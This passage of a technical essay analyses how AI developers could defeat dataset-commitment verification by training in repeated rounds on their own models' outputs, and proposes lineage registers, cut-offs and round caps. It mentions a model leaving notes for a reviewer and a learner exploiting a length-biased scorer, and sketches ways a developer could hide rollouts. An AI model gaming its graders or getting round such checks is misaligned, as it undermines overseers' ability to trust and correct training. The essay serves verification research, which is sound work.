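| Qwen3.5-9B, Multilingual | 43.0% | 43.1% | 46.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Verified | 59.9% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Pro | 35.8% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Multilingual | 41.6% | 45.0% | 44.6% |

Fresh rollouts had no consistent advantage, and the offline version used 59% less computing time for Qwen and 73% less for GLM. By contrast, ordinary imitation of the teacher's unfiltered rollouts on a different set of tasks lowered Qwen's score on Verified from 57.9% to 54.8%. He and colleagues expect that keeping only successful rollouts would recover part of that loss.

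Like the forked Atari agent, the student in the offline version begins with the weights that produced its data. But the student improved, while the Atari agent collapsed. One likely reason is that the teacher's scores indicated which of the student's own tokens to favour, whereas the Atari agent had to estimate the value of actions it had rarely seen. The coding runs were also fairly short, so they don't rule out a later decline.

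The result is only indirect evidence about offline reinforcement learning, because the scores measured agreement with a teacher, not success at the task. The experiment doesn't show how much a coding agent would learn from its recorded successes and failures alone.

### Excluding feedback and excluding agency

A verifier can infer from a sound commitment to one round of training that the learner had no influence on its own training data. The learner could not try a new action during the run, receive a reward for it and build on it. The verifier still cannot rule out that the learner is an agent, because a fixed dataset can teach it to pursue goals over many steps.

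Agent A's bad habits can pass to model B in the same way. If A had learned to leave notes for a reviewer, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did, and the notes remained in the committed rollouts, B might learn to leave them too. The commitment does rule out using B's own attempts to search for more tricks. Offline reinforcement learning could still lead B to combine recorded actions in new ways, but B could not test those combinations until after the run.

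If B is a capable agent, that is no evidence that the developer broke its commitment, since imitation alone could explain it. A verifier that wants a system without agency has to test B's behaviour directly and examine the data, even if the commitment is sound.

Opening random documents can help with the second task. If a developer hid 800,000 rollouts, as many as DeepSeek sampled from R1, in a dataset of 10 billion documents, a verifier who opened 30,000 documents at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one. Recorded commands or long chains of reasoning would be easy to recognise, but the verifier would still have to ask which model wrote them and how the developer selected them. A smaller set of rollouts could escape notice, and a short answer written by an earlier model may look like any other web page. To enforce a ban on data from earlier models, the verifier would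 therefore need evidence of the documents' origin as well as their date.

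## How repeated rounds bring on-policy feedback back

A developer can follow every rule for a single run and still train a model on its own outputs, by dividing the training into rounds. It commits to a dataset D₁ and trains on it, which gives a model with weights θ₁. It then has this model attempt some tasks, scores the attempts, commits to the results as D₂ and trains again:

$$D_1\to\theta_1\to D_2\to\theta_2\to D_3\to\cdots$$

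Each hash predates its run, each run uses only committed data, and each checkpoint follows from the one before. A verifier who checks the rounds one at a time will find nothing wrong. But D₂ depends on θ₁, so what the model learned in the first round determines what it trains on in the second. Developers can do this without deceiving anyone, and many already train models this way for ordinary reasons.

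Starting every round from fresh random weights doesn't break the feedback loop, because the second learner can still learn to imitate the first learner's behaviour from D₂.

### A protocol that accepts the loop

Choi and colleagues exclude online and reinforcement learning from their protocol but allow a developer to receive datasets one after another. The developer computes a new seed from each dataset and continues training in the order that the seed determines. Choi and colleagues do not discuss a developer who generates each new dataset with the model it has just trained. This developer fits their description of receiving datasets in sequence, but is doing a coarse form of the online or reinforcement learning they exclude.

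The stated conditions allow very short rounds. Each dataset has to be large enough that nobody can find a chosen order by brute force, and the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data. For example, a developer could read a dataset of 128 rollouts in two batches of 64. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to divide the rollouts between the batches, far more than the 4.3 billion values of s_rand. A round could therefore consist of two updates, so a developer could satisfy both conditions and still refresh its data more often than standard implementations of GRPO do. This is an inference from the conditions, and the statistical tests might work poorly on such small segments.

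### A worked example

Suppose a model can solve a type of problem with strategy A, which succeeds 60% of the time, or strategy B, which succeeds 20% of the time. At first it chooses A in 10% of its attempts. In each round, the developer collects 1,000 attempts, keeps only the successes and trains the model on them until it chooses A and B in the same proportions as they appear in those successes.

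| Round | Share of A before | Successes with A | Successes with B | Share of A after | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60 | 180 | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 150 | 150 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 300 | 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 56% |

A succeeds three times as often as B, so each round triples the odds of choosing A, from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1. Training longer on the first file would not keep raising the odds. That file contains 60 successes with A and 180 with B, so a model that matches it chooses A 25% of the time, regardless of the number of passes.

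*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule for language models. The target for each round gives every answer a probability proportional to its reward times its probability under the previous model. Answers with no reward get zero probability, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to one.

### When one dataset would have been enough

The developer in this example could have got a better result in a single round by keeping the failures. The full record of the first 1,000 attempts has 60 successes in 100 tries with A and 180 in 900 with B. An offline reinforcement learning method can use these rates to train the model to choose A every time, which gives a success rate of 60%. The rates can't be calculated from the filtered file, which contains only the successes and has three times as many with B as with A.

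Repeated rounds matter most when the good behaviour is at first too rare to appear in the dataset. Suppose one task requires a move X, a second requires X and then Y, and a third requires X, Y and Z. The starting model makes each move with a probability of 1%, and the scoring program gives no credit for partial solutions. The model will then solve the third task about once in a million attempts, so a dataset of 1,000 attempts at it almost certainly contains no success for any algorithm to learn from.

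A developer who trains in rounds can begin with 1,000 attempts at the first task, of which about ten succeed. If training on those successes makes X reliable, about ten of the next 1,000 attempts, now at the second task, succeed, and the same happens with the third. After three rounds and 3,000 attempts, the model has learned to do something that the starting model would need about a million attempts to do even once.

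In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its working for addition problems and trained it on its correct answers. In the basic version of the method, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. The starting model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, so a single file of its rollouts would have held very few correct answers to the longer sums.

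### Filtered fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Keeping the successes and training on them looks like supervised learning, but at the start of each round it follows the gradient of reinforcement learning. Take one question, and let J(θ) be the probability that the model answers it correctly. The reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Differentiating J gives

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)].$$

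The filtered file contains only correct answers, so the average gradient of supervised training on it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid R(y)=1]=\frac{\nabla J}{J}=\nabla\log J,$$

as long as the model still has the weights that produced the file. Supervised training on the model's own successes therefore raises the logarithm of its success rate.

The numbers from the example confirm this. Suppose a single logit z sets the model's chance p of choosing A. The model's success rate is J = 0.2 + 0.4p, and its derivative with respect to z is 0.4p(1 − p). At p = 0.1 the derivative is 0.036, and dividing it by the success rate of 0.24 gives 0.15. The supervised gradient is A's share of the file minus p, or 0.25 − 0.10, which is also 0.15.

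Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove the general result and extend it to other algorithms. When rewards are 0 or 1, REINFORCE raises J, filtered fine-tuning raises log J, and GRPO approximately raises the arcsine of √J. All three functions increase with J, so they have the same optimum for a single question.

With many questions, the choice of function changes how much each question counts. Under the logarithm, a small gain on a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time counts 50 times as much as the same gain on one it answers correctly half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the logarithm as the direct counterpart of ordinary supervised training. Davis and Recht accept this interpretation only when a question has a single correct answer, and they see no general reason to prefer any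 function to J.

Zelikman and colleagues had already described their method as an approximate policy gradient. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) also links its method to policy gradients, assuming that right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem differ in only a few steps.

*RL-STaR* (2024) disagrees, arguing that the two methods have fundamentally different training dynamics. It emphasises that Zelikman and colleagues' method builds on a pretrained model's existing tendency towards correct reasoning, which can suppress wrong intermediate steps even without a reward for each step. This is a reasonable objection to applying one method's convergence proofs to the other, but it makes little difference to a dataset commitment, because each new file depends on the previous model either way.

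The equality with the policy gradient holds exactly only for the first update of a round. After that, the learner has moved away from the model that wrote the file. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that filtered fine-tuning then maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u,

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;J(\theta_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[R(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right].$$

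The bound and the true success rate are equal at the start of the round and move apart as the learner changes. In the example, when the model chooses A 25% of the time, the bound is 26% and the true success rate is 30%. If it chose A 90% of the time, its true success rate would be 56%, but the bound would be about −2%. Training on the first file raises the bound, which peaks when the model chooses A 25% of the time, so it would pull a model that chooses A more often back toward 25%. Sampling again makes the bound equal to the true success rate at the new weights, and the model can continue to improve.

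The same limit makes it safe to train on successes for a long time. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that removing failures from the dataset gives the objective an upper limit, which keeps training stable, whereas training on failed answers with negative weights can ruin the model.

### What happens as rounds get shorter

If the developer makes one update per round, every update uses rollouts from the current weights, so the training is on-policy reinforcement learning by definition. A continuous range of schedules lies between that extreme and a single fixed dataset. The next table uses the one-logit model and eight updates in total. Each update adds to the logit four times the difference between the file's share of A and the model's, and the files contain exactly the expected proportions. The step is large to keep the table short.

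| Rounds | Updates per round | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 86% |
| 8 | 1 | 93% |

Four rounds give most of the benefit of fresh rollouts before every update. The size of the gain in this table depends on the toy model, but the result suggests that a developer may get most of the effect of on-policy training without coming close to training on-policy.

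### Refreshing the data every hundred updates

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model. They varied how often the copy that generated the rollouts received the learner's latest weights, from only once, before the run (offline training), to every update (fully online training).

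Most of their runs used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer, y_c, is better than the other, y_r, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the learner, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the learner close to it. Training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the reference model. The answers can come from any source, so DPO suits a fixed file.

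GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Standard versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not. They ran GRPO only with new answers sampled for every update.

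DPO on the model's own answers is also close to a policy gradient at the start of a round. If the reference model is the current learner and each pair combines a random correct answer with a random wrong one, the average first update follows

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla\log J-\nabla\log(1-J)\big)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\log\frac{J}{1-J},$$

which raises the odds of a correct answer. This is an inference from Davis and Recht's identity, applied once to the correct answers and once to the wrong ones.

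Lanchantin and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and for following general instructions. In the mathematics runs, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. In the instruction runs, another language model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers to prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. The first three columns below give accuracy on mathematics tests. The last two give scores on the instruction-following tests AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4-1106) and ArenaHard (judged by GPT-4o).

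| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new answers every 5 updates | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, fully online | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
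| GRPO, fully online | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO produced about half the improvement on Math500 and AlpacaEval, and refreshing the answers produced most of the rest. On the mathematics tests, refreshing every 100 updates did as well as refreshing at every update. The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the ranking of the refreshed methods on that test is weak evidence of which is better.

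The instruction-following results are less uniform. On ArenaHard, training with a refresh every ten updates led to a score 7.4 points below that of fully online DPO, well outside the margins of error, but on AlpacaEval the two scores were close. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use with these runs' settings.

A changing reference model does not explain why offline training fell behind. In the mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model only during refreshed DPO, not offline DPO. But they kept it fixed in all the instruction runs, where the gap was even larger.

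### From refresh intervals to rounds

Each refresh, made every s updates, amounts to a new round. The instruction runs lasted 1,500 updates, so a developer who committed to each new set of answers would have filed 150 datasets at ten updates per round, 300 at five, and 1,500 with fully online training. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, which may have come before the run ended, so the final models may have gone through fewer rounds.

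The paper does not give the length of the mathematics runs. The training set had about 257,000 problems and each update used 64, so one pass would take about 4,000 updates. If a run lasted one pass, refreshing every 100 updates would mean about 40 rounds, and refreshing every ten would mean about 400. A shorter run would have proportionally fewer rounds.

Lanchantin and colleagues published no commitments, but hashing their datasets would not have slowed them down. A round of 100 updates, with two answers of at most 2,048 tokens to each problem, comes to about 105 MB, which takes a fraction of a second to hash. The sequence of 40 datasets could have passed the checks for fixed-data training, and the resulting model would have matched one that trained on-policy.

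A problem that motivates excluding on-policy training also returned in the refreshed runs. The model that scored the instruction answers tended to score long ones higher, and the learner exploited this, so its answers generally grew longer in both the fully online and the periodically refreshed runs. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for this when they chose the best checkpoint, and the AlpacaEval scores in the table also control for length.

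The mathematics runs gave another sign that periodic refreshes act like on-policy training. The learner's choice of next token became much less varied, whether the answers were fresh at every update or refreshed periodically. This drop did not appear with offline DPO, but variety was measured on the training answers, which the offline learner had not written.

These experiments cover one 8-billion-parameter model, but together with the four-stage method of Tian and colleagues, they make it likely that a modest number of rounds can replace continuous sampling for mathematics. Neither paper tests agents that act over hundreds of steps.

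### Methods that already work in rounds

Zelikman and colleagues published one of the earliest round-based methods for language models. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it a few examples of worked reasoning. In each round, the model attempted the training questions, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on that reasoning, rather than the latest version.

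The model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, so progress eventually stops. To get past this, the method gives the model the correct answer to a failed question as a hint, prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and removes the hint before training. With these hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round. Overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning steps.

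On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the basic method took 36 rounds to reach 10.1% accuracy, while training GPT-J to give answers directly reached 5.8%. Repeated rounds help only if the starting model sometimes succeeds, and the smaller GPT-2 could not begin improving even on addition. Davis and Recht argue that, in reinforcement learning generally, no version of the policy gradient helps if neither the model nor its developer can produce correct answers.

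Singh and colleagues applied a similar loop to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. They sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. Several rounds improved the models more than one round did, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models overfitted the small set of problems. The researchers chose rounds over continuous sampling because generating new data throughout training is expensive for large models. A developer may therefore have a commercial reason to prefer training in rounds, which a dataset commitment allows.

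They too restart from the original model in each round, which better preserves its other abilities. Restarting also makes the rounds harder for a verifier to detect. If a developer runs ten rounds this way, the final weights come from one short run that starts at the original model and uses only the tenth dataset. The chain of checkpoints shows a single round of fine-tuning, and the developer could truthfully describe it as one. The only trace of the other nine rounds is in the data, because the model from round nine wrote the dataset for round ten.

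*CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, follows this pattern. Each round adds newly verified recordings of successful actions to all the earlier ones and fine-tunes the same base model on the whole collection. The developers then switch to online reinforcement learning to get past a plateau. This suggests that rounds of imitation may not fully replace on-policy training for agents, but these rounds used only successes, and adding recorded failures might have allowed further progress.

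Preference training also commonly works in rounds. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) has the current model write several solutions to each problem, pairs better solutions with worse ones, and trains the next model on those pairs with a version of DPO. It repeats this until performance stops improving, and reports better results than supervised fine-tuning or a single round of DPO.

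Two rounds can be enough for researchers to call the data on-policy. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to describe in words what individual features inside a language model respond to. The explainer writes the answers for a first round of DPO, and the improved explainer writes the answers for a second. The paper calls the second dataset on-policy, although it is complete before the second round begins, so a developer could have committed to each dataset before training on it.

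Mistakes can also build up from one round to the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that the model from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next. If noisy preferences have biased that model, the bias enters the next round's objective and may grow with each round. A bad habit that earns a high score could spread in the same way, since each new model imitates it and can develop it further.

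### Feedback without a reward

A model can influence its later training data even if nobody rewards its actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An expert first demonstrates a task, such as steering a car in a racing game, and the learner imitates the demonstrations. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels every situation it gets into with the correct action. The developer adds these labeled situations to the dataset, trains a new learner on all of it and repeats the process.

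The method corrects a weakness of plain imitation, where one mistake can take the learner into unfamiliar situations and lead to more mistakes. If the learner errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, as bad as failing at every step.

DAgger trains the learner on situations it reaches itself, which reduces the bound to roughly uTε, where u is the most harm a single mistake can do if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1 and the same error rate in those situations, the bound is about 1.

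A developer could commit to each DAgger dataset before training on it. This is not reinforcement learning, because the data would contain no rewards and the learner would imitate only the expert's actions. But the learner's behaviour would still determine which situations appear in the next dataset. A verifier could reasonably accept this if the goal is to exclude reward-driven search, but not if the goal is to exclude all influence of the learner on its own training data.

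### How few rounds are enough

When all the options are visible from the start, a learner needs very few rounds. The theory of batched bandits studies this case. Suppose a learner has T attempts to divide between two options with unknown success rates, and sees the results only at the end of each batch. After about t attempts at each option, it can identify the better one unless their success rates differ by less than roughly 1/√t. If batch k brings the total number of attempts to t_k, that batch wastes at most about t_k/√t_{k−1} successes. Even a learner who sees every result immediately cannot avoid losing about √T in the worst case. Allowing each batch to lose that much gives

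$$t_1=\sqrt{T},\qquad t_k=\sqrt{T\,t_{k-1}}=T^{\,1-2^{-k}}.$$

For a million attempts, the first four batches end after about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 attempts, and a fifth can cover the rest. Five rounds therefore get within a modest factor of the result from a million rounds. This calculation ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

Tasks with many steps can need more rounds, because the learner may have to master one step before it can reach the next. The example with moves X, Y and Z takes one round per move. Research on deployment-efficient reinforcement learning studies how to keep the number of rounds low when deploying each new policy is expensive or risky.

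Ross and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of rounds DAgger needs. If each round collects unlimited data, the limit grows almost in proportion to the length of the task. With only a few recordings per round, the limit in their basic proof grows with the square of the length, although they expect a finer analysis could make it nearly proportional again.

For a task of 100 steps, that suggests on the order of a hundred rounds. These guarantees cover difficult cases, but language models that already have some ability have often needed far fewer rounds. Singh and colleagues got most of their improvement from the first couple of rounds, and Tian and colleagues used four. Even a cap of a few rounds could therefore let through much of the feedback it was meant to exclude.

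## Rules that limit feedback across rounds

To limit feedback between rounds, a verifier has to judge a model's whole lineage instead of one run at a time. That requires a lineage register, which lists every run that shaped the model's weights or produced a model that wrote some of its training data. The register and the caps, gaps and amendment rules discussed here are inferred from how feedback passes between rounds, and no published scheme appears to use them.

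Suppose a developer that has never trained a language model before registers three runs:

| Run | Starting weights | Data | Filing date | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pretraining | Random, from the beacon value of 2 March | 10 billion web documents | 1 March | 2 March | 30 June |
| B, fine-tuning | Final weights of A | 50,000 demonstrations | 1 March | 1 July | 5 July |
| C, fine-tuning | Final weights of B | 200,000 transcripts | 19 July | 20 July | 22 July |

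Each filing predates its own run, but the weights of A and B already existed on 19 July, so either model could have written the transcripts.

### Filing the data for every stage first

The strongest rule requires the developer to file the data for every stage before the first stage begins. Here, all three datasets would have been due on 1 March. If s is the seed from the beacon value of 2 March and the settings are fixed, the final weights of the three runs are

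$$W_A=F_A(D_A,s),\qquad W_B=F_B(D_A,D_B,s),\qquad W_C=F_C(D_A,D_B,D_C,s).$$

As with a single run, nobody could compute these weights or any intermediate checkpoint without s, so none of the datasets can contain a rollout from any model in the lineage.

The evidence is a single log entry containing a Merkle root over all the stages, their order and their settings. Including this root in the seed for run A would tie A's starting weights to every later dataset, so the verifier would not have to rely on dates alone.

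The filing must not leave any choices open. If the developer files a million demonstrations and picks 50,000 of them after testing A, the choice can convey about 286,000 bits of information about A's behaviour.

A developer could still evade the rule by repeating the whole pipeline. After run C, it could sample rollouts from the final model, add them to its fine-tuning data, file everything again and pretrain a new model from a new seed. Every dataset would then predate all of the new model's weights, even though the old model generated some of the data. To catch this, the register has to include every model the developer had when it filed the data.

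Requiring developers to file all their data before a run would prevent even honest ones from training away problems they find later. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix the problems before release. A developer that had filed all its data could still find such problems, but it would have to block the behaviour with a separate filter or start again from pretraining.

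Practising on small models before filing would reduce surprises. Microsoft AI tests design and data decisions on a "ladder" of models, the smallest of which uses 365 million parameters for each token. The results of such tests influence the filed data, so the practice models belong in the register too.

### Accepting only old data

Under a cut-off rule, every document must have existed before a set date, and someone other than the developer must confirm that it did. If the cut-off is 2 March, when A's seed became known, no document can come from A, B or C. An earlier cut-off also excludes text from other companies' models. A cut-off at the end of 2017, for example, would exclude practically all text written by large language models. However, the developer could still look at A before choosing among the old documents. Filing everything first would prevent this.

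Web archives are a good source of dates. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each yearly cut-off from 2013 to 2024. They dated each page by when Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected it. A page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but the collection date still gives the latest possible date, which is all a verifier needs. The archive should also timestamp its copies so that nobody can add pages to an old collection.

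Library catalogues are less reliable. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. A check of 3,978 documents against the Internet Archive's records found 13 scans from lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. None of the 13 could be identified from its recorded date. Kocur also searched the corpus for later words such as "gestapo", for ISBNs and for years after 1918. Some matches were false alarms, such as a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968.

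Later text from one of his two sources still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. The same share of a 15-trillion-token dataset would be 6 to 57 billion tokens. If the transcripts for run C average 5,000 tokens each, they total only one billion tokens, so a whole round of feedback could go unnoticed within an error rate that seems tiny.

Even a correctly dated document can contain newer text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that can produce some details of the Second World War, even though it was trained on English text from before 1931. They say modern text can get in through wrong dates or later insertions, such as an editor's introduction. They also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scans sometimes add modern facts. A verifier therefore has to check when and how a document was transcribed, as well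 as when it was written.

Older transcription software avoids this problem but makes many more errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on its transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%.

A cut-off lowers a model's scores more when it is much further back. Yan and colleagues' 2013 model averaged 39.4 on seven benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for their 2024 model. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 36.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 48.8%.

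### Newer models in the later tuning

A model trained only on old text continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so with further examples, and few old books contain suitable ones. Three of these projects used newer models to fill the gap:

| Model | Source of the tuning examples | What newer models did |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | Old reference books, talkie's own answers and its chats with Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in the chats |
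| TypewriterLM, small set | 1,000 answers based on old texts | Claude Opus wrote the instructions |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 287,860 answers based on old texts, with questions from a model tuned from TypewriterLM | A language model filtered the pairs |
| DatedGPT | About 60,000 question-and-answer pairs per year, based on that year's web pages | Qwen3-4B selected the pages, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned them into pairs |

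A cut-off date for pretraining data does not prevent later online training on a model's own outputs. Talkie was built from pre-1931 text, but in its second stage of tuning, it wrote answers, a 2026 Claude model compared them to supply rewards, and talkie trained on the results while it continued to write new answers. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also discloses this step. The judge's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

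Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this inevitably gave talkie some modern habits. After the training, a smaller version spoke in lists. They hope to use their own vintage models as judges in future, which would reduce the modern influence but leave the feedback in place.

Luo et al. and Yan et al. set stricter limits on the text, allowing answers to contain only words from the source document and a short list of function words such as "the". A program rejects any answer that breaks this rule. This makes it hard for later facts to get in, but an answer's meaning still depends on how the words are arranged, so a newer model could pass on its habits using only the permitted words.

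Testing what a model knows would not reveal whether a later model helped write its training examples. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports that none of its tuned models correctly named a president or major event from after its cut-off. This is good evidence that no later facts leaked in, but a later model could help write examples without adding later facts. For example, a transcript in which B sorts a list of numbers would contain no datable facts.

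Kocur avoids the problem by training models that only continue text. A developer who wants a helpful assistant under a strict cut-off would need people to write the examples, and would have to either file them before the first run or exempt them from the cut-off.

### Banning outputs from the developer's own models

The lineage includes every model that wrote training data, so a ban on outputs from the lineage, read literally, would exclude all model-written text. A more practical version bans outputs from the developer's own models and from any outside model that learned from them. The developer could then use an unrelated teacher model, which cannot feed the learner's behaviour back into training unless the developer shows the teacher the learner's attempts.

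Under this version of the rule, DatedGPT's tuning data would pass and talkie's would fail. TypewriterLM's small set would probably pass, but its large set would fail because a model related to the learner wrote the questions.

The developer would have to record the origin of every document in the dataset. Each leaf of the Merkle tree could name a person, an archived page or an outside model. Where possible, someone other than the developer should sign the record. For example, the company that runs an outside model could sign the hash of each answer it supplied.

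Developers already make claims about the origin of their data, but often for a different purpose. Microsoft AI states that it pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens without synthetic data from language models, and never distilled from other companies' models. After pretraining, the model went through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, as well as self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of a close relative. This is consistent with the company's claims but would violate a ban on training on outputs from the developer's own models. A developer that trained entirely on a rival's outputs could satisfy that ban.

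A dishonest developer could label its model's transcripts as human work, pay a contractor to submit them as human work, or have an outside model paraphrase them. Statistical tests for model-generated text give only partial evidence. Even an honest developer may break the rule by accident, because people post a public model's answers online and the next web crawl collects them.

The rule also prevents a developer from using its own models to clean, translate or label data. Under this rule, Luo and colleagues would have lost their 287,860 pairs and kept about a thousand.

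### Letting a custodian choose the data

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a public data trust that would collect web data, license it to commercial developers and check that they train on nothing else. The trust is meant to give the public a say in AI development and a share of the revenue. It could also limit feedback if it chose each dataset without seeing the learner's outputs or test scores.

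The custodian itself would file the dataset's hash. To check that a developer used the data, Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret pairs of inputs and answers in it. A model trained on the data should give the planted answer to each secret input, and other models should not. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that changing 0.01% of an image dataset can be enough to make a model give a chosen caption for a chosen image. They are not sure that any method meets all their requirements, and a model could learn the planted answers even if the developer also trained it on other data. To rule out other data, they rely on re-running segments of the training.

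A developer might influence the custodian by lobbying or bribing its board. The developer could also pass on feedback through ordinary requests. If it tests B and then asks for more geometry and less poetry, B's behaviour has shaped the next dataset. The custodian should therefore accept requests only before the first run begins.

Human feedback data needs particular care. The proposed trust would hold data that includes people's rankings of model outputs. If the trust supplied rankings of B's answers for run C, run C would receive B's rollouts with a form of reward attached, even though the custodian had chosen them independently.

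An honest developer would give up control over its data and pay royalties. The trust would also have high costs, including the computing power to re-run training segments for every developer.

### Capping the rounds or spacing them out

A cap requires a way to count rounds that a developer cannot defeat by restarting from old weights. Let r be the number of feedback rounds behind a dataset D or a model with weights W. A dataset counts as 0 if none of the developer's models could have influenced it. Otherwise,

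$$r(D)=1+\max_{W'} r(W'),\qquad r(W)=\max\big(r(W_{\text{start}}),\,r(D)\big),$$

where W′ ranges over the developer's models that existed when it filed D. Random starting weights count as 0. This gives 0 for A and B and 1 for C. A model that comes from ten rounds of self-generated data counts as 10, even if each round restarted from the same pretrained model.

To enforce a cap on rounds, the verifier needs filing dates and a complete list of the developer's models. Otherwise, a developer could cheat by running nine rounds in private and registering only the tenth. Because a few rounds can restore much of the gain from on-policy training, only a cap of zero would reliably exclude feedback. That cap still allows fine-tuning, but only on data that the developer's models could not have influenced.

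A required gap between rounds slows feedback but doesn't stop it. With 30 days between the end of one run and the next filing, 40 rounds would take more than three years, but four rounds would need only three gaps, or 90 days. The gap would also force an honest developer to wait a month before training away a dangerous flaw.

A more effective rule would require developers to commit each dataset before the previous run begins. The transcripts for C would then have been due by 1 July, before B existed, although A could still have written them. Under this rule, a model can't write data for the next run, only for later ones, so two runs allow at most one additional round of feedback.

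### Starting each round from new random weights

Shavit proposes starting every run from pseudorandom weights, which a verifier can check using the seed. The first update of a round would then not be exactly on-policy, because the learner's initial weights would differ from the weights that generated the rollouts.

The rule leaves the feedback through the data intact. In the earlier example with two strategies, a new model that learned to match each round's file would improve just as much from any starting point, because the improvement passes from one round to the next through the file.

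Starting each round from fresh weights takes much more compute. If fine-tuning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten rounds from one pretrained model use as much as 1.1 pretraining runs. Repeating the pretraining for each round raises the total to 10.1, about nine times as much. The extra compute might discourage a developer from doing many rounds, but it would burden honest fine-tuning just as heavily.

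### Changes during a run

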